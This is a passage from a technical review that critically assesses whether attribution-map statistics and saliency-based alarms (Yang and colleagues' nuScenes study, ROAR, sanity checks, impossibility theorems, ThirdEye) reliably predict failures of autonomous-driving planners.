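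The scores also depend on the network. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) trains the network itself to get better insertion and deletion scores. UniAD's higher insertion score under EAGLE (0.876, against 0.836 for GenAD) therefore doesn't mean that EAGLE's maps are more faithful for UniAD.

A further problem follows from the formula for $F$. If the search ranks every patch, the increases in $F$ add up to

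$$F(V) - F(\varnothing) = (\lambda_{\text{suf}} + \lambda_{\text{nec}})\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance between the original path and the path the planner produces from six blank images. The map thus explains why the planner chose this path over its blank-image path. Suppose that a planner with blank images continues straight ahead, and that in the real scene a pedestrian on the left and a parked van on the right each push the path one metre away from them. The pushes cancel, the path stays straight, and $d$ is zero. Hiding either one alone would move the path by a metre. But when the van joins the set, necessity rises by one metre and sufficiency falls by one metre, so with equal weights its score is zero. The pedestrian's score is zero as well. A narrow gap between two hazards is a scene that a safety monitor ought to notice, and here the map would consist of whatever small differences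 remain, enlarged by the division by the total.

### Retraining on masked images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposes a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The test hides the part of every image in the data set that an attribution map ranks as most important, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on masked images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliarity with the masks. In a trial on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until the test removed informative features.

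Integrated Gradients did badly under this test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). On small CIFAR-10 photographs, a retrained network kept its accuracy until about 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest were gone. This could mean that the ranking is poor or that the remaining pixels carry the same information.

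Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is removed. Suppose a planner brakes for the brake lights ahead and ignores a red traffic light that nearly always accompanies them. A faithful map marks the brake lights. If someone hides them in every training image, a planner retrained on those images can learn to use the traffic light instead and may drive just as well, so ROAR counts the correct map as wrong. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained networks, so it indicates which features matter in the data set more than which ones a particular network uses. A safety assessment needs to establish which features the network in the car uses.

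ROAR scores also seem to depend on a map's shape. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* suggests that two rival methods scored slightly better than its own only because their maps were smooth. The difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version prepared for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a large missing block.

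The computation required is a serious obstacle for planners. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats. This required 120 training runs, so the paper used CIFAR-10 instead of the much larger ImageNet. A planner would also need a map for every moment in its training data. At 21 minutes per map, computing UniAD's maps for even 100 nuScenes drives would take about two months.

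Shifting part of the image, as Bojarski and colleagues did for PilotNet, needs no retraining and leaves no blank areas. The change is still artificial, but it differs from the masking used in the search, so it would test these maps more independently than insertion and deletion do.

### Scrambling the network

If a map describes what a network learned, erasing that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

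Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late layer, changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which requires no training.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. With signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but without them the maps stayed similar. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, bright pixels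 tend to get large scores from almost any network. Yang and colleagues drop the signs before they compute their three statistics. They suggest using a faster gradient-based method, but if someone chose Integrated Gradients, the entropy might mostly measure how brightness is distributed in the street image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these checks depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, the maps for a trained network and one with random weights may both highlight the object, because there is nothing else to mark. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

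Later methods have tended to pass these checks. Those in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) passed, although each result comes from the paper that proposed the method. Two other papers use methods closer to that of Yang and colleagues. *SUNY* (2023) also builds maps from necessity and sufficiency, and its maps for an example image changed clearly when the weights changed. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports a pass on synthetic images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the checks to networks that output the positions of objects as well as their labels, which is closer to outputting a path.

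Yang and colleagues report no randomisation check. Their method would probably pass, since it works by running the planner, and a scrambled planner would respond differently to masking. Passing would be only weak evidence that the maps are right, because a map can change completely and be wrong both before and after scrambling. A more useful experiment would scramble the planner, compute the entropy of its maps, and test whether this entropy still predicts the original planner's errors. If it predicted them equally well, the entropy would be measuring the scene rather than what the planner relies on.

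### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the real input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the features' effects add together, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

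The theorem is about a user who tries to infer from a feature's score how the network would respond to changes in that feature near the actual input. For instance, the user may want to know whether the output would change at all. Sensitivity is the chance that the user's rule detects such a response when it exists, and specificity is the chance that the rule correctly reports none, each taken for the least favourable network. For every possible rule,

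$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin already achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof relies on the network's behaviour far from the input. Suppose the only feature is the brightness of a brake light, which is 0 in the black baseline and 1 in the real image. One planner brakes in proportion to the brightness. Another reaches full braking at a brightness of 0.5 and stays there. Neither brakes at 0 and both brake fully at 1, so a complete method must give the light the same score for both. But if the light dims by a tenth, the first planner brakes less, while the second still brakes fully. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction to show that a sufficiently flexible network can combine any behaviour near the input with any score, and that ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

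Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, which may not be worst cases, using eight standard data sets and ten networks for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is less damaging to attribution maps than it seems, because the experiments treated single pixels as features. One pixel rarely has much effect on the output, and a patch covering a whole cyclist is a much easier case.

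The theorem also leaves some questions that attribution can answer. Plain gradients reliably show the effect of sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network repeatedly with the exact change the user cares about. The search by Yang and colleagues already comes close to this for testing what happens when someone paints over a patch. To test what the planner would do if the cyclist were a metre closer, it would be better to use an image with the cyclist a metre closer.

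The theorem does not formally cover their search, because the search is not linear. For example, the parked van in the narrow gap would get a substantial score if it were the only influence on the path, but it gets zero when the pedestrian is also present. The idea behind the proof still applies. Two planners could drive identically, producing the same path for every real street image, but have different maps because they produce different paths for images with painted-over patches.

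Attribution scores could still help predict failures. The theorem only covers what a user can infer from the scores without knowing more about the network or the data, and a study that fits an attribution statistic to recorded errors adds that knowledge.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is more relevant to what happens after a software update. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here seems to mean that the ranking decides between every pair of features, which is not what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by it. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. If brake lights and red traffic lights nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a planner that relies mainly on the brake lights, and another may produce an equally good one that relies mainly on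 the traffic light. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. An engineer who wants to explain one fixed planner can accept an unstable ranking. But an alarm threshold tuned to the old planner's maps may not suit the retrained one, even if the two drive equally well.

### Attention weights

Attention weights take little computation to read, so they would suit a monitor that has to run in the car. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested how many of the places with high weights affected the steering. Their network takes images from one front camera and predicts how sharply the car should turn. It divides each image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations, multiplies the features at each location by an attention weight, and passes the result to the part that computes the steering.

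To find the places that mattered, Kim and Canny drew 500 random points in proportion to the weights and clustered them into blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time in the image and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. The share of blobs with no real effect was 62% on recordings from the company Comma.ai and 58% on recordings from a Hyundai research centre. They call these blobs spurious and remove them from the final map.

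The percentages count blobs, so they don't show what share of the attention weight was spurious. They may also be too high. If the left and right lane lines carry the same information, blacking out either one leaves the steering unchanged, and both blobs count as spurious even though the network needs at least one of them. Blacking out pairs of blobs would reveal this.

Researchers disagree about how far attention explains a decision. Kim and Canny consider the weights a suitable explanation once masking has removed the spurious blobs, and argue that the attention step has already excluded areas that don't affect the output. Chen and colleagues object that maps taken from internal activity lack a direct causal link between input and output, and that raw attention maps depend heavily on the choice of layer. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in network design. If a network has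 a single attention step between the image features and the steering, a weight near zero is fairly good evidence that the location had little influence at that moment. In a planner with many attention layers, such as UniAD, a location with a low weight in one layer can still influence the path through another. In either design, a masking test is needed to check whether a location with a high weight affected the output.

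The breadth of an attention map also depends on how the network was trained. Kim and Canny added a penalty that encourages attention to cover more of the image, and trained versions with strengths of 0, 10 and 20. As the penalty grew, the maps became wider and the entropy of the attention weights probably rose, but the average steering error on the test drives barely changed. It was 2.52, 2.56 and 2.44 degrees on the Comma.ai recordings and 1.18, 1.25 and 1.20 degrees on the Hyundai ones.

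## Do attribution statistics predict planning errors on recorded drives?

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published the most direct test so far, comparing the entropy, spatial variance and Gini coefficient of attribution maps with planning errors on recorded drives. They found a modest association in all three planners tested. The association may not come from what the planners relied on, because the study does not address some simple explanations and one of its main checks seems to have gone wrong.

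### Fitting the statistics to recorded errors

Yang and colleagues ran the public versions of UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD, without retraining them, on the 150 validation drives of nuScenes, which contain about 6,000 annotated moments. BridgeAD is a 2025 planner that reuses its own earlier predictions and plans. Each planner produced a plan at every annotated moment. For each plan, Yang and colleagues computed the ADE, the predicted-collision flag and the three statistics from its attribution map.

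To combine the statistics into one risk score, they fitted a weighted sum. For ADE they used ridge regression, which in its usual form chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(\text{ADE}_i - \beta_0 - \beta_1 H_i - \beta_2\,\sigma^2_{\text{sp},i} - \beta_3 G_i\big)^2 + \alpha\,(\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 + \beta_3^2)$$

where $i$ runs over the plans. The squared differences are small when the weighted sum comes close to the actual errors, and the $\alpha$ term discourages large weights. For collisions they used logistic regression, which turns a similar sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

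Each planner and each risk proxy has its own weights, so the method needs recorded failures from the planner it will assess. Fitting the method's four numbers amounts to training a very small classifier, although Yang and colleagues present the method as a way to audit planners without training a separate risk classifier.

Plans made half a second apart on the same street are often nearly identical, so 6,000 moments contain much less information than 6,000 independent tests. To account for this, the researchers calculated their 95% intervals by resampling whole drives 100 times. They also repeated the analysis 20 times, each time fitting the weights on a random 120 drives and scoring on the other 30. The table gives the results for the three statistics together.

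| Planner | Spearman with ADE, all drives | Spearman with ADE, held-out drives | Collision AUROC, all drives | Collision AUROC, held-out drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.310 ± 0.054 | 0.298 ± 0.088 | 0.768 ± 0.036 | 0.763 ± 0.060 |
| UniAD | 0.299 ± 0.071 | 0.322 ± 0.102 | 0.770 ± 0.040 | 0.782 ± 0.091 |
| GenAD | 0.307 ± 0.070 | 0.343 ± 0.102 | 0.765 ± 0.033 | 0.779 ± 0.073 |

Every interval excludes chance by a wide margin. Results on held-out drives are about as good as on all drives, which is reassuring but not surprising, since a model with so few weights can hardly memorise thousands of plans. The held-out drives also come from the same data set and have the same camera arrangement, so they test whether the score works on similar streets, but not whether it works in a new country, on a different car or with an updated planner.

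### The size of the effect

A Spearman correlation of 0.30 is weak for judging single plans. If errors and scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the plan with the higher risk score has the larger error in about 60% of random pairs. For collisions, an AUROC of 0.77 means that when one plan collides and the other doesn't, the collision-free plan gets the higher risk score nearly a quarter of the time.

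Yang and colleagues also tested whether the score could find the worst plans. In each held-out set, they labeled the tenth of plans with the largest ADE as high-risk, then flagged the plans with the highest scores.

| Share of plans flagged | Share of the worst tenth found | Share of flagged plans that belong to the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17–22% | 34–44% |
| 10% | 40–42% | 40–42% |
| 20% | 61–64% | 31–32% |

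The ranges cover the three planners. Thirty held-out drives contain about 1,200 plans, of which 120 belong to the worst tenth. Flagging 120 plans finds about 50 of these, roughly four times the 12 that random flagging would find, and misses about 70. The intervals are wide, and for UniAD the share found could be anywhere from 25% to 55%.

A fourfold improvement could help an engineer who has thousands of hours of recordings and time to look at only a few, but only where the human driver's path is missing or uninformative, for instance when the planner itself was driving. Where a recording includes a usable human path, the engineer can calculate ADE directly and sort the plans by it, without using attribution maps.

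The score identifies the largest errors better than the overall correlation suggests. If a correlation of 0.30 were equally strong over the whole range of errors, the AUROC for picking out the worst 10% would be about 0.67 (again assuming bell-shaped distributions). On held-out drives, the actual values were 0.81 for BridgeAD, 0.78 for UniAD and 0.76 for GenAD. For picking out the worst 30%, they fell to between 0.68 and 0.70. The statistics are therefore only weakly informative about ordinary plans and more informative about very bad ones, which is preferable for a safety tool. But a large ADE does not necessarily mean danger. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), simulated drives that ended in a collision had plans closer to the human path than completed drives did.

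The collision result is harder to translate into numbers of plans because Yang and colleagues do not report how many plans had a predicted collision. At UniAD's benchmark rate of 0.31%, about 19 of 6,000 plans would have one. With so few collisions, an AUROC of 0.77 would have an uncertainty of about ±0.12 by a standard approximation, three times the ±0.04 they report. An uncertainty of ±0.04 would require about 200 collisions, or more if the collisions cluster in a few drives. Either their collision flag is much less strict than the usual benchmark rule, or their intervals are too narrow. Publishing the count would resolve this and let readers calculate how many false alarms there are for each correct one.

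All these figures pool plans from many drives, so they don't show whether the score can warn of trouble a few seconds ahead. Suppose one drive takes place on a wet night, with entropy near 13 and errors near 2 metres throughout, and another on a sunny morning, with entropy near 12 and errors near 0.5 metres. Entropy then predicts error across the two drives, even if it doesn't change within either drive when a plan gets worse. Resampling whole drives gives a valid interval for the pooled association, but doesn't test whether it also exists within a drive. That would require calculating a separate correlation for each drive and averaging over the 150.

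Yang and colleagues warn that an AUROC of about 0.77 on recorded drives does not make a planner safe to deploy, and that the missing 23% isn't an acceptable residual risk. They describe the association as a statistical relationship across a population of plans that guarantees nothing about any single plan. They add that a map can look normal on all three statistics while the planner's reliance is unsound in some other way. They say anyone who uses the scores for operational decisions should also run closed-loop tests and check specific scenarios. The abstract has none of these warnings, so a reader who stops there will come away with a stronger impression than the appendix supports.

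### Which statistic does the work

The combined results are very similar across the planners, but the individual statistics behind them differ from planner to planner. Each cell below gives the Spearman correlation with ADE, then the AUROC for predicted collisions, on all drives.

| Statistic | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.285 / 0.721 | 0.219 / 0.691 | 0.035 / 0.606 |
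| Spatial variance | 0.093 / 0.615 | 0.197 / 0.678 | 0.298 / 0.718 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.144 / 0.647 | 0.128 / 0.628 | 0.048 / 0.602 |
| All three | 0.310 / 0.768 | 0.299 / 0.770 | 0.307 / 0.765 |

Entropy accounts for most of the association with ADE on BridgeAD, and spatial variance accounts for nearly all of it on GenAD. On GenAD, the intervals for entropy and the Gini coefficient include zero for ADE, so the combined score depends almost entirely on variance. On UniAD, entropy and variance contribute about equally. Entropy contributes slightly more on all drives and variance slightly more on held-out drives, although Yang and colleagues write that the order stays the same. Entropy is clearly better at identifying UniAD's worst tenth of plans, with an AUROC of 0.735 against 0.565 for variance.

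They conclude that attribution statistics carry a signal whatever the architecture, but that the best statistic varies between architectures. Three planners are weak evidence for a signal in every architecture. Because the best statistic varies, an entropy-based alarm tuned on BridgeAD would lose nearly all of its ability to predict ADE if moved to GenAD, a consequence they don't discuss. It is unknown whether retraining a planner can also change its best statistic, since the study includes only one version of each.

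These results can't confirm the concentration hypothesis because the signs in the tables are reversed. If high entropy were dangerous on BridgeAD and low entropy on UniAD, the table would look the same. The paper notes that the Gini coefficient "remains sign-aligned with risk" on every planner, but the reversal makes that true of any statistic. Publishing the fitted weights would be a simple fix.

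Reversing signs can also make a useless measure look slightly useful. If a measure has a correlation of 0.08 in one random split of the drives and −0.08 in the next, reversing the negative sign raises the average from zero to 0.08. This may have affected the held-out results for single measures. For example, the spread of objects in the image has a correlation with BridgeAD's error of 0.002 on all drives but 0.062 on held-out drives, where a measure with no predictive value should stay near zero. The distortion is too small to explain the main results, and it should not affect the combined scores because their weights come from the training drives.

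### Swapping the attribution method

Yang and colleagues then replaced their own maps with maps from RISE, the random-masking method, and computed the same three statistics. The combined score's correlation with ADE fell to 0.205 on BridgeAD, 0.226 on UniAD and 0.292 on GenAD, and its collision AUROC fell to 0.642, 0.651 and 0.728.

This swap rules out quirks of the greedy search, such as the way it splits credit between two cues that matter equally. But the paper's claim that a signal that survives the swap "cannot be an artifact of how attributions are computed" is too strong, because both methods divide the images into the same patches and paint over them in the same way. If patches are larger in some kinds of scene, or if a planner reacts oddly to painted-over patches at night, both sets of maps will change together. To rule out more, one could compute the same statistics from something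 that involves no planner, such as an edge map of the camera images. If the entropy of an edge map predicted errors equally well, the attribution method would be unnecessary.

The individual RISE statistics are also quite uncertain. Five of their nine collision AUROCs have intervals that include 0.5, such as 0.512 ± 0.103 for UniAD's spatial variance, so the statement that every statistic keeps the same sign under RISE means little. The interval for the combined score on GenAD is ±0.109, more than three times as wide as with the original maps, so the drop from 0.765 to 0.728 could easily be chance. The intervals may be wider because the RISE maps covered fewer moments.

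The paper suggests that RISE predicts risk less well because its maps are less faithful. The results do not fit this very neatly:

| Planner | RISE insertion score | Lead of the new maps over RISE on insertion | Lead on deletion | Lead on collision AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.652 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| UniAD | 0.735 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| GenAD | 0.594 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

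RISE predicts collisions best on GenAD, the planner where its insertion score is lowest. GenAD is also where the new maps have their largest lead on insertion and their smallest lead on AUROC. Deletion is more consistent with the explanation that more faithful maps predict errors better, because the new maps' leads on deletion and AUROC follow the same order across the planners. Both patterns are weak evidence, since there are only three planners and the faithfulness scores depend on the network as well as the map. A better test would compare moments within one planner to see whether the statistics predict errors best when the maps are more faithful.

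### What the scene alone predicts

Attribution maps probably look different at crowded junctions than on empty roads, and planners may also make larger errors at crowded junctions. To check whether this explains their results, Yang and colleagues derived three control variables from the annotated objects, one for each attribution statistic. They matched entropy with the number of visible objects, spatial variance with the spread of object centres within each image, and the Gini coefficient of the attribution weight with the Gini coefficient of the object counts across cameras.

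Object layout predicted little. The three controls together reached a correlation with ADE of 0.137 on BridgeAD, 0.034 on UniAD and 0.231 on GenAD, and AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.64. Adding the attribution statistics raised the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.80. The comparison is least certain for GenAD, where the interval for the controls is ±0.192, so for ADE it overlaps heavily with the interval for the attribution statistics. On BridgeAD and UniAD, the controls did about as well on held-out drives as on all drives. Only GenAD fits the paper's description of the controls getting worse on held-out drives while the attribution signal holds up.

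Yang and colleagues call these controls "maximally favorable" to the alternative explanation because each targets the same aspect of the scene as the statistic it competes with, but that doesn't make them good predictors of risk. They count a parked car 60 metres behind as much as a pedestrian 4 metres ahead, and they ignore the lanes, the weather and the light. Two of the ten additional controls in the paper's appendix predicted collisions better than all three matched controls combined. Counting the objects within 5 metres gave a collision AUROC of 0.665 on BridgeAD, and counting the objects to the left and right of the car gave 0.669 on UniAD. Each also beat at least one attribution statistic on the same planner.

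The other eight additional controls are the car's own speed (ego speed), the number of barriers and cones, the average number of radar points per object, the speed of the nearest vehicle, the average speed of road users within 20 metres, the number of road users, the number of vehicles getting closer, and the share of objects that can move. The next table compares the best single control, all ten controls together, the attribution statistics, and everything combined.

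| Predictors | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE: best single control | 0.155 (radar points) | 0.399 (ego speed) | 0.054 (barriers and cones) |
| ADE: ten controls | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.025 |
| ADE: attribution statistics | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| ADE: all thirteen | 0.332 | 0.478 | 0.309 |
| Collisions: best single control | 0.665 (objects within 5 m) | 0.669 (objects to the side) | 0.648 (ego speed) |
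| Collisions: ten controls | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Collisions: attribution statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Collisions: all thirteen | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

On UniAD, the car's speed predicts ADE better than the attribution maps do, with a correlation of 0.399 against 0.299. This fits a known weakness of nuScenes. According to *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simple network given the car's own motion and no images gets competitive planning scores on the data set, and many end-to-end planners rely heavily on the same information. An attribution map computed over camera pixels cannot show reliance on speed, because speed is not a pixel input. Yang and colleagues say that their framework recovers this weakness from the structure of the attribution maps, but the speed control revealed it without any contribution from the maps.

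A more serious problem is that, on BridgeAD and GenAD, the model fitted to all ten controls can score lower than a single control. On GenAD, ego speed alone has a collision AUROC of 0.648, but adding the other nine controls lowers it to 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A fitted model can always match ego speed by giving the other nine a weight of zero. Rank-based scores can slip a little when variables are added, because fitting minimises a different measure of error, but a drop below chance on the data used for fitting suggests a fault. For ADE, the ten-control model has less than half the score of its best single control on both planners.

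The ten-control models could be weak for several reasons. Four of the controls are undefined at some moments, such as when there is no vehicle to measure, and filling these gaps poorly could spoil the fit. A few very large errors could also dominate the squared differences in the ridge regression, and the penalty could work badly if the controls are on very different scales. Whatever the cause, these models cannot support the paper's conclusion that, on these two planners, attribution structure "absorbs essentially the entire risk-relevant scene signal". That conclusion requires a fair test of how well the controls predict errors, and the GenAD models did not provide one.

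The model seems to have worked properly on UniAD, and on BridgeAD for collisions. These results are the study's best evidence that the maps contain information beyond the controls. Adding the attribution statistics to the ten controls raised the collision AUROC from 0.689 to 0.794 on UniAD and from 0.702 to 0.802 on BridgeAD. It also raised UniAD's correlation with ADE from 0.405 to 0.478, so speed accounts for only part of what the maps predict. With the three matched controls, the statistics had added 0.22 to the AUROC on UniAD and 0.18 on BridgeAD. The better controls cut both gains roughly in half, and it is unclear how much would remain if the controls were improved further. The appendix gives no intervals for any of the ten-control results.

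### What the planned path would predict

Yang and colleagues left out every control derived from the planner's own path: its length, final displacement, sideways offset and curvature. They regard these as near-substitutes for ADE and predicted collisions, which would make the controls look stronger than they should. This reasoning holds for some quantities, such as the time until the planned path meets another car, which is almost the same thing as the collision flag. But it doesn't hold for path length, because a long plan can be accurate.

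Path length matters because a longer plan has a larger ADE for the same relative error. For example, if two three-second plans at steady speeds each run 5% too far, one covering 30 metres and the other 10 metres, their ADEs at two points per second are about 0.9 and 0.3 metres. If the planner also relied on a small area far down the road for longer plans, its maps for those plans would have lower entropy. Low entropy would then predict a large ADE even if the planner were equally reliable on long and short plans.

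Controlling for ego speed only partly deals with this, because a car waiting at a light that has just turned green has zero speed but a fairly long plan, while a car braking for a queue has a high speed but a short plan. Errors may also be large at both low and high speeds, since a planner starting from rest has to predict when the human driver pulled away, and high-speed plans are long. A correlation that measures only a steady rise or fall would miss this pattern. That may be why ego speed has almost no correlation with ADE on BridgeAD (0.061) and GenAD (0.007), although one would expect at least a weak correlation.

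The manoeuvre could confound the results in the same way. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports how a planner with three camera views divides its attention under different route commands. On left turns, the front-left camera got 36.9% of the attention and the front-right 23.6%. On right turns, they got 15.1% and 32.8%. On straight stretches, the front camera got 59.5%. If the remaining attention on turns went to the front camera, the Gini coefficient across the three views is about 0.11 for left turns, 0.25 for right turns and at least 0.26 for driving straight, so a Gini alarm in that car would largely track the navigation command.

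The same planner gave 13% of its attention to the strip of road it was about to drive on, although the strip covers only 2% of the grid of image features. The location and spread of the attention therefore depend partly on the shape of the path. These figures are attention weights from a different planner, so they do not apply to the maps of Yang and colleagues. But they make it likely that attribution statistics contain information about the manoeuvre, and turning is presumably harder to plan than following a straight lane.

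If so, the maps could still be predictive, but each would take up to 21 minutes to show that the car is turning, which is already clear from the path the planner produces anyway. Anyone who wants to use attribution statistics as a warning signal should therefore show that they improve error prediction once the path is known. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* applies this standard to a related signal, testing whether a planner's internal representations still improve failure prediction after accounting for the car's own state and its planned path. The same analysis of attribution maps would need no new maps, only the existing statistics, the recorded plans and a few more columns in the regression.

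### Replication and newer planners

No independent replication of the study seems to have appeared, and the paper gives no link to code. The data set and the planners' weights are public, so a replication is possible in principle. Computing the maps for all three planners would take about four months if they ran one after another on hardware like the study's, although many machines could share the work. Releasing the roughly 18,000 sets of three statistics along with the errors would take much less work, and would let readers check the signs, the ten-control model and the effect of path length.

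Yang and colleagues tested three planners, all of which produce a path directly, without reasoning in language. They do not claim that their result holds for other architectures or camera arrangements. Several newer planners are vision-language-action models, which build on a language model and may write out their reasoning before choosing a path. *TuringPAI* notes that researchers have used attribution maps less on such models. It compares two versions of a vision system and finds that the more efficient version's maps tend to concentrate on key objects, with less weight on sky, buildings and vegetation. The paper treats this as a sign that the efficient version keeps the important cues, but under the over-reliance theory the same narrowing would be a warning. Nobody has checked either interpretation against the planner's errors.

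In some experiments on a planner that reasons in language, shifting its attention changed its driving. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) added a bias to Alpamayo-R1's attention to detected road users in 50 simulated lane changes. A larger bias moved the path further. Applying the bias in only the first 8 layers of the network moved the path by 2 centimetres, and applying it in all 36 layers moved it by 68 centimetres. Attention therefore influences the path in this model, and a statistic computed from the early layers alone would probably miss most of that influence. The path tended to shift towards the road user who received the extra attention, which is not obviously safer. The experiment did not test whether the planner's ordinary attention pattern predicts its failures.

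*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) links a network's internal activity to its planning errors using linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to extract a particular quantity from that activity. Here the probes extract the model's predictions of what surrounding vehicles will do. In near-collisions, the models attended to the critical vehicle too late, and replacing their wrong predictions with correct ones often led to a safer plan. The entropy, variance and Gini coefficient of an attribution map would probably miss this failure, because a faithful map gives no weight to a vehicle the model has not yet responded to.

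## Do attribution maps warn of failures in simulated driving, and better than other signals?

Simulator tests can show whether an attribution map changes early enough for someone to take over before a crash, which tests on recorded drives can't. The main simulator tests of map-based alarms used single-camera steering networks, which are far simpler than UniAD. In the first of these tests, the alarms caught nearly every failure, but it is doubtful that they were responding to danger itself. Signals that take less computation later did better.

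### Learning to predict errors from maps

The idea of an alarm based on maps predates these simulator tests. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a driving network, PilotNet, on 54,000 images and made a VisualBackProp map for each image. They then trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict from the map the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the human driver's. This uses much more of the map than entropy or a Gini coefficient does, because the second network receives the value and position of every pixel. It can therefore learn that weight on the kerb means something different from weight on the sky.

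An accurate driving network makes too few mistakes to train an error predictor on, so Mohseni and colleagues took their training maps and errors from a weakly trained version of PilotNet. They also had to copy PilotNet's early layers into the predictor to get its training started, perhaps because the maps contain less information than the original images.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of predictor on the camera images. They counted a steering error above five degrees as unsafe, following *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018), which describes a failure predictor trained for a camera-based driving model. The table shows the share of unsafe errors that each predictor caught.

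| Steering-wheel angle | Predictor using maps | Predictor using camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped a lot on nearly straight roads, a little in moderate turns and not at all in sharp ones. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate, and an alarm that sounded on a random 42% of images would also catch 42% of the errors. The predictor that used maps may have caught more errors only because it raised the alarm more often. The figures for sharp turns are also hard to interpret because PilotNet receives no instructions about which way to turn at a junction, and its errors there are large. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that this may be why the predictor caught more of them.

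A map is computed from the image and a fixed network, so a model could in principle work out anything in the map from the image alone. If the advantage on straight roads is real, the information is easier to learn from the map with 54,000 examples, and more data might shrink the gap. Mohseni and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend using simulators to measure failures such as collisions.

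### How ThirdEye raises an alarm

ThirdEye needs no examples of failure. It compares each new map with maps from normal driving and raises an alarm when a score computed from the map is unusually high. Stocco and colleagues built it for DAVE-2, whose output is a steering angle between −25 and 25 degrees, and computed the maps with a method called SmoothGrad:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x}$$

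Here $f$ is the steering angle, $x$ is the camera image and each $\varepsilon_k$ is a different sample of random noise. A plain gradient map can change sharply when the image changes only slightly, so ThirdEye averages over 20 noisy copies of the image to smooth this out.

The system then reduces the map to one of three scores. Mean intensity is the average value over all pixels. The frame-change score is the average difference between the current map and the previous one. The reconstruction score is the error a separate network, called an autoencoder, makes when it compresses the map to two numbers and rebuilds the map from them. The autoencoder was trained only on maps from normal driving, so its error should be larger on unusual maps.

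Single frames can be noisy, so ThirdEye groups the scores into short windows and takes the highest score in each. It fits a gamma distribution to the window scores from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile, which should give false alarms in 5% of normal windows. If each window lasts one second, that is 180 false alarms in an hour of normal driving, although neighbouring ones would often merge into one longer alarm.

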